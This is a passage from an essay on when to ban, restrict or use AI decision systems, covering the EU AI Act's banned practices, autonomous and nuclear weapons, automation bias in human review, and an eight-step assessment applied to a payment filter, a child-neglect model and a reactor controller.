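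Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that this right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity, and wants the law to protect people's ability to act for themselves in other ways. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, oppose the view that machines should take over because people decide badly, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations as well as accuracy. That is a good reason not to settle the matter by error rates alone, though an official with a heavy caseload may not give those considerations much time either.

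Language models also weaken the premise that machines can't give reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. The plan was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if they agreed. The claimant would get a hearing and written reasons, but the model's text might not describe how it reached its recommendation, and a referee with five minutes might not have thought the case through. The written reasons might therefore be neither the model's nor the referee's.

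Huq identifies a narrower problem with using general statistics to blame someone. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is, while a friend can see that it is. If it were red, only the friend's belief would change. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's doesn't deter them, because their actions don't affect whether they are punished. A bank can reasonably block a payment because similar payments are often fraudulent, but a court shouldn't convict the customer for that reason. Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human decision, because governments mostly use machine learning to predict rather than to blame.

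### The practice is wrong in itself

Some practices wrong people even when nobody makes a mistake. In social scoring, an authority combines records from different parts of a person's life into a score that determines how it treats them. A tenant might lose a place on a housing list because of unpaid library fines and friends the authority considers unsuitable. If that is unjust, more accurate records would not fix it.

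A more accurate machine can do more harm when it is used for a harmful purpose. Suppose a government outlaws a religion that has 1,000 secret members in one city. Its police would miss 400 of them and jail 600. A machine that errs half as often would miss 200, so the government would jail 800.

This argument applies to people as well as machines. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) quotes Weizenbaum's rule for computer scientists, "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". One reason to legislate about machines in particular is that they make such practices cheap. A government that relied on clerks could afford to score only a few citizens in detail, but with software it can score all of them. Huq similarly argues that machine decisions lower the cost of using state power in general.

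Agreeing on which practices are wrong is hard. A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant has not repaid earlier ones is also scoring past behaviour, and few people want to ban that. The difference seems to be that the bank's records are about the same kind of conduct as its decision. A landlord who checks an applicant's debts is somewhere in between, and testing the software cannot show whether that is acceptable.

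### Handing over the task wears away skills and institutions

People lose skills they don't practise, and they may need those skills when the machine fails. Suppose doctors misread 2% of scans and a machine misreads 1%. Suppose also that the machine is out of service on 5% of days, and that doctors who have lost practice misread 10% of scans on those days. The average error rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%, which is still lower than the 2% if doctors read every scan. Handing over the task would raise the error rate only if the doctors misread more than 21% of scans on the days the machine is out of service.

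The average error rate leaves out the worst cases. An attack could put every hospital's machine out of service for a month, or a new disease could appear that the machine was not trained to detect. If no doctor could still read scans well, nobody could label examples to train a replacement. A hospital can guard against this and keep using the machine by having doctors read some scans unaided. If they read one scan in ten this way, the error rate on ordinary days rises only from 1% to 1.1%. Research is needed to determine how much unaided practice doctors need.

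Institutions can also lose a function when a model replaces a person. A court, for example, may clarify the law for later cases when it settles a dispute. Huq notes that a model's goal has to be fully specified in advance, while judges can work with open-ended criteria and let their meaning develop. Even if an AI judge made half as many mistakes on contract claims as a human judge under current law, that error rate wouldn't measure how well it would notice that the law had become outdated.

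*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a reported Estonian project in which an AI system would decide claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing a robot judge, but the design is a sensible answer to the risk of lock-in, provided enough unusual cases are appealed. Huq likewise argues that a person doesn't have to decide every case, because the law can develop elsewhere.

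### The European bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. Most of the bans have conditions or exceptions:

| Practice | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Banned if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation | Same condition |
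| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original context of the data |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Banned if based only on profiling or personality; software may support an assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | No exception |
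| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses allowed |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexuality | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data allowed |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed, normally with prior authorisation, to find certain victims and missing people, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and find suspects in listed serious crimes |

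An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bans have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). Making these generators more capable only worsens the harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had supported a ban on sexual deepfakes because existing rules dealt mainly with their spread on platforms.

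The ban on predicting crime from a profile alone fits Huq's point about blame, since it requires evidence about what the person did. For the ban on inferring emotions, the Act's preamble cites both doubts about the science and the unequal power of employers and employees. Better evidence could remove the doubts, but employees might still be unable to refuse. If unequal power were the main concern, the ban should also cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails. Such software falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

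Police face recognition is different because the exceptions show that lawmakers would accept it for serious enough purposes. Greater accuracy would reduce wrongful stops but also make it easier to track everyone through a city.

### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Limits on those systems come from governments' own commitments and from international talks.

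In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision itself. The narrower wording would allow a machine to alert a president to incoming missiles. Sparrow raises the same difficulty about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to identify targets, since it is unclear how much of the decision is theirs.

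These commitments are political promises that other countries can't easily check. They rest partly on responsibility, but reliability is also a strong reason for them. No government can collect a record of real nuclear launches, and a single false alarm could kill millions of people. Most of the doubt about a machine's reliability would remain even if it made half as many errors as officers do in exercises.

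Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, but no treaty on them was in force in late 2026. The Geneva talks require consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most want. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting the rest. The first kind is weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, so evidence that a weapon behaves predictably could take it out of this category. The second is weapons designed or used to target people. The grounds for this ban are closer to Sparrow's, so a better test record would not exempt a weapon from it.

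Sparrow doubts that a requirement for a person to approve each attack would last. Combat is becoming faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and a country whose weapons wait for approval may lose to one whose weapons don't. A treaty would help with the last problem only if countries could verify that others were complying, which could be hard because whether a drone waits for approval may depend on a software setting.

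### Therapy and schools

In 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Licensed therapists there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state's regulator said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and protect therapists' jobs. Nevada passed a similar ban the same year, while Utah allowed mental-health chatbots under rules on disclosure and privacy.

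Evidence could remove the concern about patients. If good trials showed that a chatbot helped patients as much as therapists did and handled emergencies safely, Illinois would have much less reason to ban it on those grounds. The state could license the chatbot, as it licenses therapists. Weizenbaum would still object, because he didn't think a patient's recovery was enough to justify using a computer as a therapist.

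In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported that month. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. The most natural argument for such rules is that a student who hands in a perfect essay written by a machine has practised very little, a problem that more reliable AI would make worse.

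Whether the bans help students learn is still an empirical question. Students may well learn more when AI explains things or gives them practice than when it does the work for them. If studies confirm this, schools could allow AI tutoring and forbid AI that writes the homework, which would restrict one use of AI instead of a whole group of users.

The rules and proposals can be sorted by what they forbid:

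| What is forbidden | Example | Main argument | Could evidence remove the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practice | Social scoring | Wrong in itself | No |
| A practice | Intimate images without consent | Wrong in itself | No |
| A function | Predicting crime from a profile alone | Reasons and individual evidence | Only doubts about accuracy |
| A function | Inferring emotions at work | Reliability and unequal power | Only doubts about reliability |
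| A function | Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Responsibility and reliability | Hardly, since real launches can't be tested |
| A function | Choosing people as targets (proposed) | Responsibility and respect | No |
| A domain | Therapy in Illinois and Nevada | Reliability | Largely |
| A class of user | School students | Loss of skill | Yes, for uses that improve learning |

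## Deciding a case: use, restrict or exclude

A law can rule out a whole practice, but a bank or government agency usually has to decide about one system at a time. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, a discussion outline for a computing conference, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) asked who gets to decide whether a project goes ahead, what real alternatives exist to current practice, and what happens after a moratorium. They didn't offer a procedure for making the decision.

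Much of a procedure for deciding whether to use, restrict or exclude a system already exists in published proposals and safety regulation. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. Safety regulators have a longer tradition of deciding which risks to allow. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out in 2001 how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes these decisions. HSE said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

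### Eight steps

| Step | Question | If the answer is unfavourable | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alternative | What does the job now, and how often does it fail? | Measure it before going on | Barocas and colleagues |
| 2. Target | Does the model predict what the decision-maker cares about? | Change the target or exclude | Wang and colleagues, Green |
| 3. Delegation | May a machine make this decision at all? | Exclude, or allow advice only | Green |
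| 4. Required failure rate | How often may the system fail dangerously? | Exclude if no achievable rate is tolerable | HSE |
| 5. Evidence | Does the evidence show that it meets that rate? | Look for a guard | Littlewood and Strigini |
| 6. Guard | Can a simple, separately checked component limit the harm? | Exclude until better evidence exists | Hobbs and colleagues |
| 7. Reversibility and scale | Can the operator undo a mistake, and how many people can one fault affect? | Restrict the use or release it in stages | HSE |
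| 8. Reopening | What would change the verdict? | Set a review date anyway | Pan and colleagues, HSE |

The assessor checks the target and the delegation before the failure rate, because a good test result can't make up for a wrong target or for delegating a decision that should stay with people. These checks also take little work. If a guard is added, the assessor returns to the evidence, since the learned component may then need to meet only a looser limit.

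To decide whether to delegate a decision to an algorithm, Green first asks whether the use crosses a "red line", such as violating basic rights, and then how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could take over decisions that follow fixed rules. People should mainly or entirely make decisions that require balancing conflicting aims in individual cases, even if the algorithm predicts well. Many decisions involve both fixed rules and discretion. For example, a benefits office could let software check whether a claimant's income is below the limit and leave a caseworker to judge whether the claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment.

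To set the failure rate, an assessor can start from HSE's three regions of risk. An unacceptable risk rules out the activity whatever its benefits, apart from exceptional cases. A tolerable risk is allowed if the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable, and a broadly acceptable risk normally needs no further action. HSE's guidelines put the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and treat a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both. These figures cover only deaths, so for a payment filter or a benefits system somebody has to choose a limit without such a precedent.

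### Comparing expected losses

The obvious way to choose between a system and its alternative is to compare their expected losses. For each kind of failure, the operator multiplies its probability by its cost, and then adds up the results. Suppose a bank now screens payments with hand-written rules and is considering a learned filter. With invented costs, a million payments give:

| | Missed fraud, at €50 each | Wrongful blocks, at €5 each | Total |
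|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 400 (€20,000) | 3,000 (€15,000) | €35,000 |
| Learned filter | 250 (€12,500) | 1,000 (€5,000) | €17,500 |

At 100 million payments a day, the learned filter saves about €639 million a year. The comparison is sound for these losses because they are small and frequent, so the bank can measure them.

Comparing expected losses becomes unreliable when a loss is rare. Suppose the learned filter could also break down in a way that stops most card payments in the country for days, at a cost of €50 billion. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, this adds only €5 million to the expected annual loss. If it is 1 in 50, it adds €1 billion and reverses the result. The bank can't tell from experience which chance is right, because after ten years without a breakdown it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the annual chance is below about 26%. HSE doesn't treat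 a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to a thorough search that finds nothing.

A second difficulty is that an average does not limit the risk to any one person. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in its cost-benefit calculations. Suppose a learned controller saves a factory £5 million a year but gives each of ten neighbours a 1 in 100 chance of being killed. The expected loss is a tenth of a death, or £100,000, so the comparison strongly favours the controller, even though each neighbour's risk is 100 times HSE's limit for the public.

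Correlation can also make two very different risks look the same. If 1,000 hospitals have separate systems, each with a 1% chance of an outage on a given day, about ten are out at once and their neighbours can take the patients. If all 1,000 share one system with a 1% chance of an outage, the expected number is still ten, but when the system fails, every hospital is out and patients have nowhere to go. An expected-loss calculation can account for this by including the harm from overloaded hospitals, but the hospitals would then need to know the probability of failing together, which is usually the hardest number to obtain.

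HSE's framework avoids some of this by applying the limit on individual risk first and weighing costs against benefits mainly below it. An operator can do the same by comparing expected losses only between options that already meet the required failure rate.

### When to hand a case to a person

An operator doesn't have to choose between automating every case and automating none. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding which cases a pattern-recognition system should decline. Let q be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, e the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, acting costs qe on average and handing the case over costs r. The system should therefore act only if

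q < r/e.

With a review cost of 2 and an error cost of 100, the system acts only when q, its probability of error, is below 0.02, meaning it is more than 98% confident. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give the same rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, with the error cost set to 1. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the rule to any measure of loss, so that the system hands over a case once the expected loss reaches the review cost.

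The general version is useful when mistakes have different costs. Suppose paying an invalid refund claim costs a shop €40, refusing a valid one costs €10 in lost business, and having staff review a claim costs €2. If f is the chance that a claim is invalid, paying it costs €40f on average and refusing it costs €10(1 − f). The shop's agent should pay when f is below 5%, refuse when f is above 80%, and send the remaining claims to staff.

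The rule requires accurate probabilities. If a model is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, acting on those cases costs an average of 10 each in the first example, five times as much as reviewing them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold, and they train models to predict that directly.

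A fallible reviewer changes the threshold too. Suppose the reviewer accepts a share a of the system's wrong answers and never spoils a right one. Handing over a case then costs r + aqe, and the system should act if

q < r / [e(1 − a)].

Review is worth paying for only when the system's chance of error on a case is above a threshold. That threshold doubles from 2% to 4% if the reviewer misses half of the errors, and rises to 10% if the reviewer misses 80%.

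### Is the review real?

If a filter makes 100 million decisions a day, handing 1% of them to human reviewers means a million reviews a day. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 10,400 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A bank with 1,000 reviewers could give each case only 29 seconds. Reviewers also can't decide within the filter's 100 milliseconds, so a million customers a day would have to wait.

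Even with enough time, people often accept wrong advice. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that most research contradicts their main assumption, that people can provide this oversight. Police in London judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining the algorithm's output often doesn't help, and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

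*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that gives an idea of the size of the effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If reviewers caught errors at these lower rates, the threshold for handing over a case would rise, by the formula above, from 2% to about 10% for the inexperienced group and 4.4% for the very experienced group. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures trust in supposed AI advice rather than the effect of a real product.

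*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Doctors offered correct advice scored 84.9%, and those offered advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

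The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided, while correct advice helped them a great deal.

Reviewers seem to learn to distrust a bad system only if they find out about its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, facts, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded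 them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. The researchers had chosen hard two-option questions, which people answered with an average accuracy of 47%, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist. Experts should do better on familiar cases, but operators mostly hand over unfamiliar ones.

Human review sometimes works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. Green cites a study in which staff overrode many of the Allegheny child-welfare tool's errors, and others in which people did better when they had to give their own answer before seeing the algorithm's. Over-trust isn't the only way review goes wrong, since judges often override recommendations to release defendants.

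An operator can test its own reviewers by slipping cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. If they catch 30%, the assessor should use 30% in the calculation, regardless of the reviewers' formal authority. Telling the reviewers their results would also give them the feedback that the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed.

### A payment filter

The alternative to the filter is the bank's hand-written rules, since people can't check 1,157 payments a second. The model learns from early disputes, which are an imperfect target, but whether a payment was fraudulent is a fact that usually comes to light later. Few people would object to a machine making a provisional decision about one purchase. The bank can test a limit of 1 wrongful block per 1,000 legitimate payments with a few days' data, provided it lets some blocked payments through. Nobody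 can show that a model that changes every night exposes card details at a rate as low as 1 in 10 billion, but a guard can keep those details out of the filter's output.

The decision depends on how easily a refusal can be reversed and how many customers are refused. A refused customer can often pay another way, but the filter refuses 100,000 customers a day, and a traveller with one card may be unable to pay for a room. The bank should use the filter with restrictions: a separate limit for travellers, staged release of each new model, and a quick way for customers to confirm that a payment is theirs. Customers can replace reviewers because only they know immediately whether they made the payment, but the bank needs a secure way to identify them.

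### A model that predicts child neglect

Suppose a child-protection agency wants a model to predict which children will be neglected, so that it can decide which families to investigate. Staff now judge each report by telephone, and the agency should measure how often those judgments are wrong.

The deciding factor in this case is the target. The agency has no complete record of neglect, because much of it happens unseen. The Allegheny tool instead predicts foster care placements and repeat reports, which the agency does record. These depend partly on the agency's own past decisions and on which families neighbours and teachers report. If officials watched poor families more closely in the past, the model will predict which families are watched more closely. A hospital that used costs as its target could switch to diagnoses, but the agency has no good replacement. Hospitals record injuries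 more independently, but many neglected children are never injured.

Human review wouldn't fix this. Staff might catch a wrong address or an outdated record, but they would have no better list of neglected children to compare the scores with. The agency should therefore exclude the model from decisions about investigations. Using it to offer voluntary help is easier to defend, because a mistaken offer of childcare does less harm than a mistaken investigation. However, the agency would still be sending help to the families it already knows.

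### A learned controller for reactor shutdown

A reactor's shutdown system has a clear target, and hardly anyone would insist that a person make a decision needed within seconds. Suppose the reactor needs one emergency shutdown a year, and a failed shutdown would give each nearby resident a 1 in 10 chance of dying. To keep a resident's annual risk to one in a million, the system can fail at most once in 100,000 emergencies. HSE would probably require a lower failure rate, because it gives extra weight to accidents that could kill many people or affect future generations.

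The operator needs 300,000 emergencies without a failure to satisfy the zero-failure bound. A simulator could provide them in three weeks, with 100 copies running at once and each emergency lasting ten minutes. But a simulator contains only the emergencies its builders thought of, described by physics they believed to be right. HSE distinguishes this ignorance from uncertainty, in which people know what matters but not how likely it is. In the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, cooling water turning to steam could, under certain conditions, sharply increase the rate of fission and so the heat. A controller trained and tested on a simulator that left out this effect could pass all 300,000 tests and still fail in the reactor.

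The controller therefore fails the evidence step, and the guard step doesn't change that result. The natural guard is a conventional shutdown system, which responds the same way every time, as Rabanser and colleagues note that reactor protection must. But that system already does the whole job without the controller. The operator could restrict the learned controller to triggering additional shutdowns, with no ability to prevent one. The main drawback would be false alarms.

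| Case | Verdict | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Payment filter | Use with restrictions | Wrongful blocks above the limit for any group, or a new market |
| Child-neglect model | Exclude from investigations | An independent record of neglect |
| Reactor controller | Exclude from sole control | A way to verify the trained controller, or a task that the conventional system can't do |

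The filter needs the most specific reopening conditions because it is the only system in full use. Pan and colleagues recommend writing such conditions into the reliability case, the document that sets out the claim and its evidence.

### Who has to prove it

Both Green and HSE put most of the burden on whoever wants to introduce the risk. Green would require an agency to publish its justification, including evidence that any planned human review works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. The practical case for putting the burden there is strong, because the operator has the data, chooses the system and gains from it, while a person the system wrongly flags may not know it exists.

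Human-review rules tend to shift the burden the other way. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did make a mistake, but their superiors had chosen a tool whose matches officers would have to reject nearly every time.

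The strongest argument against placing the burden of proof on the new system is that doing so protects bad existing practice. If telephone staff wrongly dismiss a third of serious reports, a rule that requires proof only for the model keeps them in place indefinitely. HSE itself warns against "paralysis by analysis", where people use a demand for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. Measuring the existing practice first partly answers this objection, because it reveals the failures of that practice too. The amount of proof required should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

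### Withdrawing a system

Some systems fail the procedure only after they are in use. Amazon, for example, scrapped its biased tool for rating job applicants. Withdrawal was probably easy because the company still had recruiters to do the work. Lawmakers can also stop the use of a system. By 2021, many places in the United States had banned or paused police use of face recognition or crime-prediction software, according to Green.

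A system becomes harder to withdraw as the alternative falls out of use. After five years with a learned filter, a bank may have nobody who understands the old rules, and the rules will be out of date. The bank could maintain them by using them to decide 1% of payments. With the losses in the earlier example, this would cost about €6.4 million a year, and it would also keep the comparison between the two filters current. An agency that relies on a model for child welfare or benefits would similarly need to keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

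The operator should decide in advance which result would lead it to stop the system and who has the authority to do so, preferably someone whose budget doesn't depend on the system's success. The operator may also need to revisit past decisions. A bank that switches off a faulty filter can leave most of the refused payments alone, because the customers have since paid another way. But a benefits office that withdraws a faulty model has to find the people it wrongly refused, which it can do only if it recorded which decisions the model influenced.
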